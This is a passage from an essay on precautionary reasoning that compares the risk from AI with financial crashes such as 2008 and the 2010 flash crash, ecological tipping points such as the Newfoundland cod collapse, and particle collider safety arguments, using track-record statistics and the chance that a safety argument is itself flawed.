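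The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 with debts of more than $600 billion. One of its creditors was the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers had considered almost as safe as a bank account. After losing money on Lehman, the fund could no longer repay its investors in full. Investors then rushed to withdraw money from similar funds, including some that had lent nothing to Lehman, and companies that borrowed from those funds for everyday expenses ran short of cash. Meanwhile, banks sold securities into falling markets and became reluctant to lend to each other.

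Governments and central banks stopped the collapse. In October 2008 the US Congress authorised up to $700 billion for a rescue, and the British government bought large stakes in several banks. Central banks lent money when private lenders would not. Without this help, many more banks would probably have failed, and the crisis might have been much worse.

The damage was still severe. World output shrank in 2009, and unemployment in the United States reached 10% in October of that year. The number of Americans in work did not regain its earlier level until 2014, and output in many countries remained below its pre-crisis trend. But most people could still use their bank accounts, food and electricity supplies continued, and most economies eventually recovered.

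### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crisis of 2008 developed over more than a year, but on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. Markets were already turbulent that day, partly because of worries about European debt, when an asset manager began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that set the pace of selling by trading volume and ignored price.

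Other firms' programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Trading volume rose even though few buyers were willing to keep what they bought, and the selling program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

According to the joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), many of the almost 8,000 shares and exchange-traded funds that changed hands that day fell by 5% to 15% and then recovered most or all of the loss. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 of them took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. By the close, the main indices were down about 3% from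 the day before.

CME, the exchange that handled the 75,000 contracts, disputed the emphasis on a single seller. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it noted that these contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume in that market and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling, and that prices had started to weaken beforehand. The seller did not dominate trading, but it could still bear responsibility for the fall in prices. If programs pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises without any new money to absorb a large sale.

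The rebound began when CME's system automatically paused trading for a few seconds, according to slides from SEC (2010). Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that broad indices, which had dropped more than 5% in five minutes, regained almost all of that in the next 90 seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Kiplinger calls the effect on ordinary investors' confidence long-lasting and devastating. But investors had just lived through the 2008 financial crisis and were watching a debt crisis in Greece, so it is hard to tell how much of their distrust came from the half-hour crash.

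The flash crash shows that programs can drive prices far from any reasonable value before people understand what is happening. It is weak evidence that such trading could cause economic collapse, because prices recovered before losses could bring down a large bank. A similar fall that lasted for days might start the fire sales that Haldane and May describe, and banks would then have much less time to raise money than they had in 2008. This combination of the two crises is plausible but has never happened.

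### Tipping points and hysteresis

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a further disturbance moves a system into a new state and keeps it from returning to the old one. The change may be permanent or show hysteresis, meaning that undoing what caused the collapse does not restore the old state. ConservationBytes' *Crying ‘wolf’ overlooks the foxes* (2013), a blog post sceptical of global tipping points, accepts that there are many local examples of both kinds of change.

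A simple model of a fishery shows how this can happen. Suppose a fish stock of size N grows each year by

rN(1 − N/K),

where K is the size of the stock without fishing and r is its fastest possible growth rate. Let K be 1,000,000 tonnes and r be 0.4. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed and slow again when the fish are crowded. It is fastest at 500,000 tonnes, where the stock adds 100,000 tonnes a year.

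A fleet can catch 90,000 tonnes of fish a year indefinitely, with the stock steady at about 658,000 tonnes. If the fleet raises its catch to just over 100,000 tonnes, it takes more than the stock can replace at any size, and the fish eventually disappear. Suppose the fleet notices the problem when 200,000 tonnes remain and goes back to catching 90,000. The smaller stock adds only 64,000 tonnes a year, so it continues to shrink, even though the same catch was sustainable before the decline.

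In this model the fish recover if all fishing stops, but in a real sea they may not, because other species may have taken their food or begun to eat their young. Even so, a collapse with hysteresis can sometimes be reversed. Global Tipping Points (2025), a research project whose partners include the University of Exeter, lists shallow lakes in Britain and the Netherlands that became clear again after people cut the phosphorus flowing into them. Kelp forests on the Pacific coast of North America recovered abruptly once sea otters returned and reduced sea urchin numbers. Plaice and hake in the North Sea recovered after governments enforced catch limits.

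### The Newfoundland cod

The cod off Newfoundland and Labrador recovered much more slowly. People had fished them for about five centuries when large trawlers raised the annual catch to around 800,000 tonnes in 1968, after which catches fell steeply. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters within 200 nautical miles of its coast and excluded most foreign ships, but its own fleet expanded. During the 1980s government scientists overestimated the stock, partly because they relied on the catch rates of commercial boats. Crews with better equipment kept finding the remaining shoals, so their catches stayed high while the stock shrank.

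In July 1992, when only about 1% of the earlier spawning stock remained, the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery. It expected the closure to last two years. Around 30,000 people lost their jobs, and the population of Newfoundland and Labrador fell by about a tenth over the following decade. The main commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024, with an annual limit of 18,000 tonnes, a little over 2% of the 1968 catch.

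The slow recovery looks like hysteresis, but other factors could also explain it. Canada allowed small catches in some years, so it did not entirely remove the original cause. The cod's main prey, a small fish called capelin, had also collapsed around 1990, and unusually cold water may have killed cod or slowed their growth. Scientists disagree about how much each of these factors mattered.

The collapse ended a way of life in many coastal towns, but it did not cause a famine. The government paid benefits to people who lost their jobs, and some crews switched to crab and shrimp, which became more abundant. Newfoundlanders could also buy food from elsewhere or move away. These options depended on other places still functioning, so how bad an ecosystem collapse gets depends partly on how many regions fail at the same time.

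### Whether the whole planet can tip

In 2012 Barnosky and colleagues argued that Earth's whole biosphere was approaching a sudden change of state. Blonder (2013), in *Are planetary tipping points real?*, considered this reasonable given how much of the planet people already use, including more than half of the available fresh water. Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013), in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, disagreed. They found convincing evidence that people can cause abrupt local and regional shifts, but no confirmation that life on land can tip as a single system.

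In *Global tipping point not backed by science, study finds* (2013), Brook gives two reasons to doubt that ecosystems will reach a global tipping point. Ecosystems on different continents are only weakly connected, so a collapse on one would not easily spread to another. They also respond differently to the same pressure. For example, warming may dry out one forest and lengthen the growing season in another. Brook and colleagues examined climate change, land-use change, habitat fragmentation and species loss, and judged all four unlikely to cause a global tipping point. They expect global change to accumulate at a fairly constant rate.

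The change would still be harmful even if it were gradual. A total that fell by 1% a year would lose about 40% in 50 years without crossing a threshold. But gradual decline gives people more time to notice and respond, which is why the dispute matters for precaution. Ellis, the paper's second author, treats the question as open and hopes, in Anthroecology's *Global Change*, that better evidence and models will one day resolve it.

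A companion article, *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points* (Lenton and Williams, 2013), describes a route to global tipping that Brook's reasons do not rule out. Lenton and Williams agree that local ecosystems interact only weakly and that global tipping has been rare, but they argue that when it did happen, it arose from processes that link the whole planet. The atmosphere and oceans can carry a change from one continent to another even if few animals or plants cross between them.

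Lenton has since led a much larger study of such processes, *The Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025), with 160 authors from 23 countries. The report's key messages describe warm-water coral reefs as already crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of global warming. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* puts the central estimate of that threshold at 1.2°C. Parts of the polar ice sheets may also have tipped, which would eventually raise sea levels by several metres. Below 2°C of warming, the Amazon rainforest could die back over wide areas, and the Atlantic current system that helps to warm north-western Europe could collapse. According to the report, the loss of this current system would radically undermine food and water security worldwide.

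These findings don't refute Brook and colleagues, who wrote about life on land. Coral reefs, ice sheets and ocean currents are outside that subject, and the Amazon is one region, although a very large one. Both views can be correct if the planet has no single tipping point but several large parts of it can tip separately. The important question is then how many would tip at about the same time.

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) is more pessimistic on this point. It rates simultaneous collapses as "likely" (a probability of about 55% to 75%) because the same pressures affect many ecosystems and each collapse can worsen others. The government has high confidence that every critical ecosystem is heading for collapse, but low confidence in the timing. It sees a "realistic possibility" (about 40% to just under 50%) that coral reefs in South East Asia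 and the northern forests of Russia and Canada will start to collapse from 2030, and the rainforests of the Amazon and the Congo from 2050. The Amazon has lost 17% of its forest, and the government considers collapse likely once the loss reaches 20% to 25%, if temperatures rise and fires continue.

The assessment describes a reasonable worst case, which is useful for planning but does not forecast what will probably happen. It draws on a literature review and the judgement of 81 experts, and the government does not present it as a scientific report. Collapses that start at the same time may unfold at very different speeds. The government expects the change to take about 10 years for the reefs, 50 to 100 years for the Amazon and perhaps up to 1,000 years for the Himalayas. These timescales fit the gradual global change that Brook expects better than the word "collapse" suggests.

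According to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*, the government was due to publish the assessment in October 2025 but released it in January 2026, only after a freedom of information request. Officials had reportedly found its conclusions too negative.

### How severe the outcomes could be

The worst financial crisis on record is probably the one that began in 1929. In the depression that followed, the American economy shrank by more than a quarter, and about one worker in four was unemployed by 1933. A future crisis could be worse than 2008 if governments could no longer borrow enough to rescue their banks. Something like this happened in Iceland, where the three largest banks had assets roughly ten times the country's annual output. The government could not save them in full, and restricted people from moving money abroad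 for more than eight years. Iceland recovered with loans from other countries and the International Monetary Fund. If every large economy were in Iceland's position at once, no one could make such loans, and payments or trade might break down for months. Many people could go hungry, especially in countries that import their food. But farms, factories and knowledge would still exist, and people could build new banks and issue new money.

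Ecosystem collapses can be harder to repair than financial ones, because governments can create money but not a new fishery or rainforest. When the Newfoundland fishery collapsed, the region lost its main industry for a generation. Failures that affect staple crops can do harm much farther away. In 2010 a heatwave, drought and fires destroyed 17% of Russia's wheat harvest, and the government banned exports. The UK assessment links the resulting rise in world prices to unrest in Egypt, Tunisia and Mozambique, and lists it among the many causes of the Arab Spring. The worst credible outcome is a lasting loss of production in several major farming regions, while their neighbours compete for the remaining food and water. Famine and war on that scale could kill millions of people and bring down some governments.

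Human extinction would require much more. In a Stockholm Resilience Centre statement (2025), Mike Barrett of WWF-UK, a co-author of the tipping points report, warns of "a truly catastrophic outcome for all humanity" if the world also loses the Amazon, the ice sheets and vital ocean currents, but such an outcome need not kill everyone. The UK assessment covers famine, pandemics and conflict between states, and warns that a sixth mass extinction of species may be under way, but it does not mention human extinction. People live in so many climates and eat so many different foods that some would probably survive even a very large failure of agriculture. A financial collapse is even less likely to kill everyone directly. Either kind of failure could contribute to extinction by provoking a nuclear war or causing the permanent collapse that Manheim fears, but the case for those further steps is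 speculative, as it is for AI.

The second premise is therefore well supported if "catastrophe" means a depression or the collapse of a region. It is plausible, but has less direct evidence, if the word means a worldwide disaster that kills millions. No documented mechanism in existing systems would be enough by itself to cause human extinction.

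## What past survival shows, and whether new risks deserve a stricter test

The most common reason for treating AI differently from markets and oceans is that the older systems have a track record. Stock exchanges have traded electronically for about 50 years without causing civilisation to collapse, and fish have lived in the oceans for hundreds of millions of years. Nobody has yet run a fully automated AI laboratory for a year. How much this difference matters depends on how long the record is and whether the system has stayed much the same.

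### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability *p* every year. The chance of *n* years without it is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have given a clean record of that length less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest value they cannot reject, the 95% upper limit, is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

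For 50 years of electronic markets, the upper limit on the yearly risk is 3/50, or 6%. This limit covers only unprecedented failures, such as a lasting worldwide breakdown of payments. The true risk may be far below 6%, but we can't tell from the record alone. If it were 1% a year, markets would still have had about a 60% chance of going 50 years without such a failure, and a 63% chance of having one in the next 100 years. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 from the record alone would take 3,000 years of electronic trading without such a failure.

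Industrial fishing has a somewhat longer record. Steam trawlers spread in the 1880s, and about 140 years without a worldwide collapse of ocean food webs rules out yearly risks above roughly 2%. The oceans' much longer earlier history can't lower that limit, because it predates industrial fishing.

Fully automated AI research has no track record, and a short one would not help much. After a single year without disaster, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 95% on the annual risk. Electronic markets therefore have a better record than AI, but it rules out only risks so high that few people believed in them. It gives no reason to think that an unprecedented financial collapse is less likely than 1% a year.

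Humanity as a whole has a far better record. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, so by the 3/*n* rule, the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is below about 1 in 67,000. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the same record to show that a yearly risk above 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity less than a 10% chance of lasting this long, and a risk above 1 in 14,000 less than one chance in a million. If the record of the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years, is relevant, the 1-in-87,000 threshold falls to 1 in 870,000.

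This method has the advantage of not needing a list of dangers. The limit covers undiscovered natural hazards as well as known ones such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. It also agrees with other evidence. Mammal species typically go extinct at a rate of no more than about two per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years.

### When the system changes

The limit for extinction applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude nuclear weapons, man-made climate change and advanced technology because people did not face them for most of the 200,000 years that humanity has survived. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000,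 more than four times the most cautious limit for all natural causes combined.

Electronic markets and industrial fishing are also recent human inventions, so humanity's 200,000-year survival record is no more evidence of their safety than of AI's. Anyone who cites that record as a reason to worry less about markets is wrongly treating them as a long-standing risk.

A system's past record can still be partly informative after the system has changed. Natural diseases, for example, now spread by aeroplane. Anyone who claims that such a disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of ending humanity has to argue that modern conditions have made the danger at least 14 times greater than it was for earlier humans. That may be true, but it is specific enough to examine.

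A short record may not reveal even a large recent rise in risk. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the average risk over the whole period, and that average can be low even if the risk rose sharply at the end. Suppose electronic markets carried no risk of total collapse for 45 years and then, after a change in how programs trade, a risk of 30% a year for the last five. They would still have had about a 17% chance of surviving all 50 years, so the record could not rule out such a rise at the usual 5% level.

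Between the 1980s and the 2008 financial crisis, American economic data were so stable that economists called the period the "Great Moderation". Meanwhile, financial firms were becoming more dependent on one another. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and his co-authors argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that the calm misled people who relied on past data, because small fluctuations hid the growing danger of a cascade of failures. The economy had been stable, but with a less connected financial system than the one that failed in 2008.

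### Failures that leave nobody to record them

A second limit on track records applies only to the worst disasters. People can find evidence of an event in their past only if they or their ancestors survived it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that historical records therefore make the deadliest events look rarer than they are.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period. Only one planet in ten keeps its intelligent life after an eruption. At the end of the period, 500 planets have had no eruption, and 50 have had one but kept their intelligent life. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50 show signs of an eruption, or 1 in 11. The true rate was 1 in 2, so an observer who relied on the rate among surviving planets would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If intelligent life could not survive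 an eruption, no observer would find signs of one. For the same reason, geologists could not discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had struck Earth within the last million years, however common such asteroids are.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this problem could distort their limit. They assumed that humans needed time to become able to study their past, and varied how long this took. In the simplest model, with a single chance step towards science, the limits never more than doubled. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so very early and would find about 1,000 years of history, whereas humans find 200,000. The distortion becomes severe only if early development is practically impossible. They consider this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000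 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is necessary. He agrees that survivors will have seen unusually few eruptions for a given true rate, but adds that long survival is itself evidence of a low rate. With the numbers above, a planet has a 55% chance of surviving each period, so its chance of surviving 20 periods is about 6 in a million. If the true rate were 1 in 11, that chance would be about 18%. An observer with a long history should therefore think a low rate much more likely, even before counting eruptions. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

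He also imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance and could have seen it destroyed. The Martian and a human know essentially the same facts about Earth's history, so they should reach the same estimate, even though the human could not have lived to find different evidence.

The dispute is not settled, partly because philosophers disagree about how people should reason from the fact that they exist. It makes little practical difference to the estimated upper limit on natural extinction risk, which both sides think is roughly right. It matters even less for markets, because a financial collapse leaves plenty of observers. People survived to record the depression of the 1930s, just as they did the collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery, and they would know if worldwide payments had broken down for ten years in the 1980s. Economists can still introduce ordinary survivorship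 bias by leaving out closed exchanges, such as the Russian ones that shut after the 1917 revolution, but they can correct this by looking up the missing cases.

People can therefore take the record of markets at face value, though it is short and markets keep changing. For AI, the problem of missing observers lies in the future, because if a failure of control killed everyone, no one would be left to improve the next estimate. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, regulators rewrote banking rules.

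### Natural selection as a safety test

Taleb and his co-authors make a stronger claim for old systems, or at least for natural ones. Life on Earth has survived trillions of small variations a day for more than three billion years. Nature may not be clever, but "its longer track record means smaller uncertainty". The paper's argument against genetically modified crops relies on this difference in track record and on a separate rule against any risk of ruin.

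Besides the length of time, the argument relies on natural changes beginning locally. A harmful mutation appears in one plant, which usually dies before the mutation can spread. Oceans, deserts and mountains also keep many disturbances in one region. Traditional breeding starts locally too, because farmers try a new variety in a few fields and drop it if it does badly. A company that moves a gene from a fish into a tomato skips these generations of trial. Farmers may then plant the same modified crop across continents within a few years, possibly before anyone notices an error in it.

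Selection also tests organisms only under the conditions they live in. A virus that has long infected one species often evolves to harm that species less, since a host that dies quickly has less time to spread the virus. The same virus may be much more dangerous after it moves to humans, as HIV was when it crossed from chimpanzees.

This history is only limited evidence of safety. Natural selection favours organisms that reproduce, whether or not they are good for people, and many wild plants are poisonous because poison protects them. More than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct. The survival of life is good evidence that natural variation will not end all life soon, but weaker evidence that it will spare a particular species, such as humans or cod. Taleb and his co-authors also argue that people would not be here today if natural variations had not been mild on a planetary scale.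 Ćirković and colleagues distrust this kind of inference, but it holds if Thomas is right.

Markets share part of this record. They are more like a forest than a genetically modified tomato in that nobody designed the financial system as a whole. Traders and firms tried different arrangements for centuries, and those with bad ones often went bankrupt.

But the resemblance is weakest in the respects that safety depends on. Selection among banks works only if bad banks fail, and governments rescue the largest ones. Selection also acts on individual firms, so a bank can thrive for years on a strategy that makes the whole system more fragile. There is only one world economy, so selection can't favor sturdier ones. Errors don't reliably stay local either. American mortgage losses reached banks across Europe within months. Trading programs are newer still, and firms can replace them long before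 a severe crisis has tested them.

An ecosystem has the long natural record that the argument requires, but a fished ecosystem has only part of it. Cod evolved with seals and cold winters but had no time to adapt to factory trawlers. Shipping can also now spread invasive species between seas that used to be separate. The long record is a reason to be wary of new human activities in the ocean, and it doesn't show that fishing is safe.

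AI research has less of this protection than either. Developers do work by trial and error, releasing one version after another, which is closer to tinkering than to building from a finished blueprint. But a company can deploy the same new model worldwide in a day, and in a rapid intelligence explosion the next version would arrive before people had learned much from the last. On this argument, the speed and scale of each trial count against AI, and electronic markets share some of the same problem.

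### How particle colliders borrowed a record

A new technology can start with a track record if nature has already done the same thing. Physicists used this idea to defend the safety of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Critics feared that collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They also feared that collisions might disturb empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

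The basic defence, which Hansson cites when he discusses novelty, was that particles from space, called cosmic rays, already cause such collisions. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, and these bodies still exist.

The first difficulty was that the two kinds of collision produce debris moving at different speeds. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, the debris flies on at great speed and may pass through a planet without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so some debris may be slow enough to stay. Physicists replied with a longer argument about cosmic rays that hit each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside newly forming stars, which would then explode. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion for each year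 that RHIC operated.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that Earth's survival does not show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because people would find themselves on a surviving planet however often others were destroyed. They looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival, such as the continued existence of the other planets and the many stars more than ten billion years old. This evidence cannot rule out the collapse of empty space, because no one could observe a collapse before it reached them. For that case they used the date of Earth's formation, about nine billion years after the Big Bang. If space often collapsed, most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They concluded that such events strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. Since natural collisions are at least 1,000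 times as frequent as those in a collider, the yearly risk from colliders is below one in a trillion.

Physicists defended the safety of the LHC with a series of arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, black holes made by cosmic rays would probably carry an electric charge, and dense stars would stop them. If that is wrong too, either a black hole made at the LHC would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still observe.

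The LHC's own record provides very little reassurance about its safety. The collider has run at high energy since 2010, and 16 years without disaster rules out only yearly risks above about 17%. Nearly all the reassurance comes from cosmic rays and astronomy.

Defenders of electronic trading can similarly cite the centuries of face-to-face trading, with their panics, bank runs and recoveries, but that record doesn't cover the new danger of programs that react to one another within milliseconds. Such reactions are how the flash crash of 2010 got out of hand.

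Grace used a comparison between AI and corporations against the argument for AI risk. This comparison also treats an existing record, that of powerful organisations, as evidence about something new. Arbital's list of differences weakens it, much as the slow debris weakened the first collider argument, because a corporation cannot copy its staff or redesign their brains. The collider's defenders could measure the differences and find other natural events without them. Nobody has yet found a natural process similar enough to automated AI research to provide comparable evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limit does not generally apply to disasters that only new technology makes possible.

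### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a good argument for safety may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

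Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the probability of the disaster is still only 1 in 1,000. The second part of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, and the first part adds almost nothing. The risk is about 1,000 times what the report claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

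The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals checked medical papers as strictly as the best ones do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of the drugs they give, although lives depend on it. The strangelet calculation for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, which is vastly higher than the risk the calculation was meant to establish.

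A calculation can be wrong because of its arithmetic, its model or the theory behind the model. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release between 4 and 8 megatons. It released 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's error was in the theory. In the nineteenth century, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats rock, he calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old.

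*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the LHC. In a talk, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write the layered defence, mentioned a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure cannot be the actual risk.

The weak point in the formula is the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. A mistake in a safety proof does not itself make anything dangerous. If someone wrote a faulty proof that dropping a pencil cannot destroy the world, pencils would be as harmless as before. Similarly, the risk from strangelets may have been very low even if the safety argument was wrong. Ord and colleagues answer the pencil example much as Hansson answers the one about the bridge, by letting the two possibilities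 cancel. They still think the LHC's defenders needed to say more about the probability of disaster if their argument failed, because even a one-in-a-million chance of killing billions of people is an expected loss of thousands of lives.

A safety argument is stronger when other independent arguments agree with it, as in the layered defence, when other people repeat the calculations, and when the same model predicts smaller accidents that people can count. Models of market crashes are easier to check in this last way, because errors about ordinary bad days soon show up, whereas nobody can check a model of an intelligence explosion against smaller ones.

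The formula applies to any claim that a system is safe. Suppose that, according to a bank's model, a loss large enough to ruin it should occur once in 10,000 years. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, and in that case a 10% yearly chance of such a loss, the overall chance is about 1 in 200 per year. Dismissing a financial collapse because a model makes it nearly impossible is therefore open to the same objection as relying on a physicist's estimate of 1 in 10⁴⁰.

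The chance that an argument is flawed has much less effect on estimates that are already high. If experts put a risk at 10%, a small chance of error hardly changes that figure, and most estimates of catastrophe from AI are far above one in a billion. When an estimate is close to certainty, the chance of error lowers it. Someone who is 99% sure of an AI catastrophe, but admits a 20% chance that the argument is flawed and would then put the risk at 5%, should lower the figure to about 80%.

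*Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that people often have to act on rough judgements. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, before it exploded, had no large statistical trials to support them. Price therefore thinks that AI's lack of a track record makes it different only in degree from other cases in which decision-makers should have listened to warnings.

### Whether newness itself matters

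In all of these considerations, as in Hansson's novelty mark, newness is a sign of something else, usually a lack of testing. Some critics suspect that people also fear new things merely because they are new.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution leads to paralysis, and that its supporters don't see this because they notice some risks and overlook others. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. People measure losses and gains from the present, so they see a new medicine's side effects as losses but the lives it could save as missed gains. Another cause is the belief that nature is benign, which leads many people to worry more about traces of synthetic pesticide on a vegetable than about the toxins the plant itself makes.

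This fits the comparison with AI quite well. Electronic markets are not natural, but people take them for granted, so they hardly see a possible collapse as a choice anyone is making. Loss aversion can also lead people to overlook the medical discoveries that slower AI research might delay. Still, a bias explains only why someone might hold a view too easily. The view may be correct, and a person who has examined the growth model and the evidence on AI feedback has reasons that do not depend on the bias.

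In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to check for bias toward the status quo. In one experiment they cite, people received either a mug or chocolate, and about 90% of each group declined to swap for the other item. Their test applies to anything that can increase or decrease. Someone who thinks an increase would be bad should ask whether a decrease would be bad too. If so, they need to explain why the present level happens to be better than those nearby, and if they can't, they should suspect bias.

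Bostrom and Ord use human intelligence as their main example because many people oppose raising it but would hate to see it fall. They accept several kinds of explanation for holding both views, including that the current level may have evolved for a good reason, or that the change itself may be costly or risky.

Someone who wants slower AI research passes the test easily, because they think a decrease would be an improvement. The test is harder for people who are content with markets. Few of them want exchanges to run ten times faster, and few want to slow them down. They could reply that banks and pension funds have adapted to the present speed, so any sudden change would be expensive. That is a fair reason to avoid sudden change, but it does not show that the present speed is safe.

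A second version of the test sets aside the disruption of changing. Suppose a technical fault forced all exchanges to trade more slowly for ten years, and everyone adapted. Would people then want the old speed back? If not, their attachment to it now is probably habit. With fishing, people can often give a good reason for preferring a middle level, because biologists can estimate the catch at which a stock replaces itself fastest, and many fleets have exceeded that catch.

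### Stricter rules for new risks

In *The Old-New Division in Risk Regulation* (1983), the lawyer Peter Huber found that American law favors old risks. For many new products, such as medicines and pesticides, a company must show that the product is safe before selling it. For most hazards already in use, the government must show that they are dangerous before restricting them. Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration makes a similar distinction.

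Huber thinks that testing new risks more strictly than old ones often makes people less safe. New products tend to replace old ones, and the old ones may be worse. If a strict test keeps a new pesticide off the market, farmers go on using the old one, which never had to pass it. Similarly, from the 1970s American air pollution law set much stricter standards for new power plants than for existing ones, which gave companies a reason to keep dirty old plants running. Politicians find it convenient to be stricter with new products because few people miss a product they never had, while a ban on an old one hurts workers and customers who know what they have lost.

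His criticism is strongest when the new thing would replace something older. An untested AI system that replaced a tired human driver in a dangerous job might reduce the total risk even if it was imperfect. An intelligence explosion would not replace any existing danger in this direct way, so testing for it strictly would not keep an older and worse version in use. Systems are also easier to change early, which is a good reason to check new ones first, but this does not excuse regulators from ever reviewing a system they once allowed.

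If governments followed one general standard of precaution, critics could measure their treatment of AI against it. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) looked for such a standard in the two places people most often contrast. Earlier researchers had compared famous cases, such as genetically modified food, which may not be typical. Hammitt's team instead collected risks from 252 publications, merged the duplicates into a list of 2,878, and drew 100 at random. For every year from 1970 to 2004, they scored each risk +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two were equal or the team could not tell.

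The average over all risks and years was −0.02, or +0.04 when the researchers gave more weight to scores they trusted. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. From about 1990 Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States, but the shift was no larger than if 3 to 6 of the 100 risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The score was equal throughout for 33 risks, although for 12 of them the researchers had found no rules at all.

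The Regulatory Review describes a much clearer reversal, in which American rules were usually stricter until 1990 and European ones afterwards. Its examples include pesticides, car emissions and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These cases are important, but the random sample was designed to avoid relying on prominent examples. The sample is also flawed, because it counts a trivial risk as much as a deadly one and compares laws as written, regardless of whether anyone enforced them. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise a later book, co-edited by Hammitt, which also concluded that both sides apply precaution occasionally and selectively.

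The study did not compare old risks with new ones, so it cannot confirm Huber's claim. It also included very few financial risks, because it excluded publications that dealt only with those. It does show that neither Europe nor the United States has applied the same level of precaution to all risks. Someone who worries about AI and ignores stock exchanges is therefore no more selective than most governments, though a critic can fairly reply that governments should explain their selectivity too.

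## Ruin, irreversibility and very small probabilities

Another common reason for treating AI differently is how bad the worst outcome would be. People rebuild after a financial crash, and some Newfoundland crews switched to crab when the cod disappeared. Human extinction would leave nobody to rebuild, and people who had permanently lost control to AI systems could not correct the mistake. Such losses are examples of ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses everything and cannot place another bet, however good the odds. The idea comes from gambling and insurance.

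### How small risks of ruin add up

Taleb and his co-authors begin *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* with the effect of repetition. If each exposure to a danger carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance that at least one of *n* exposures ends in ruin is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

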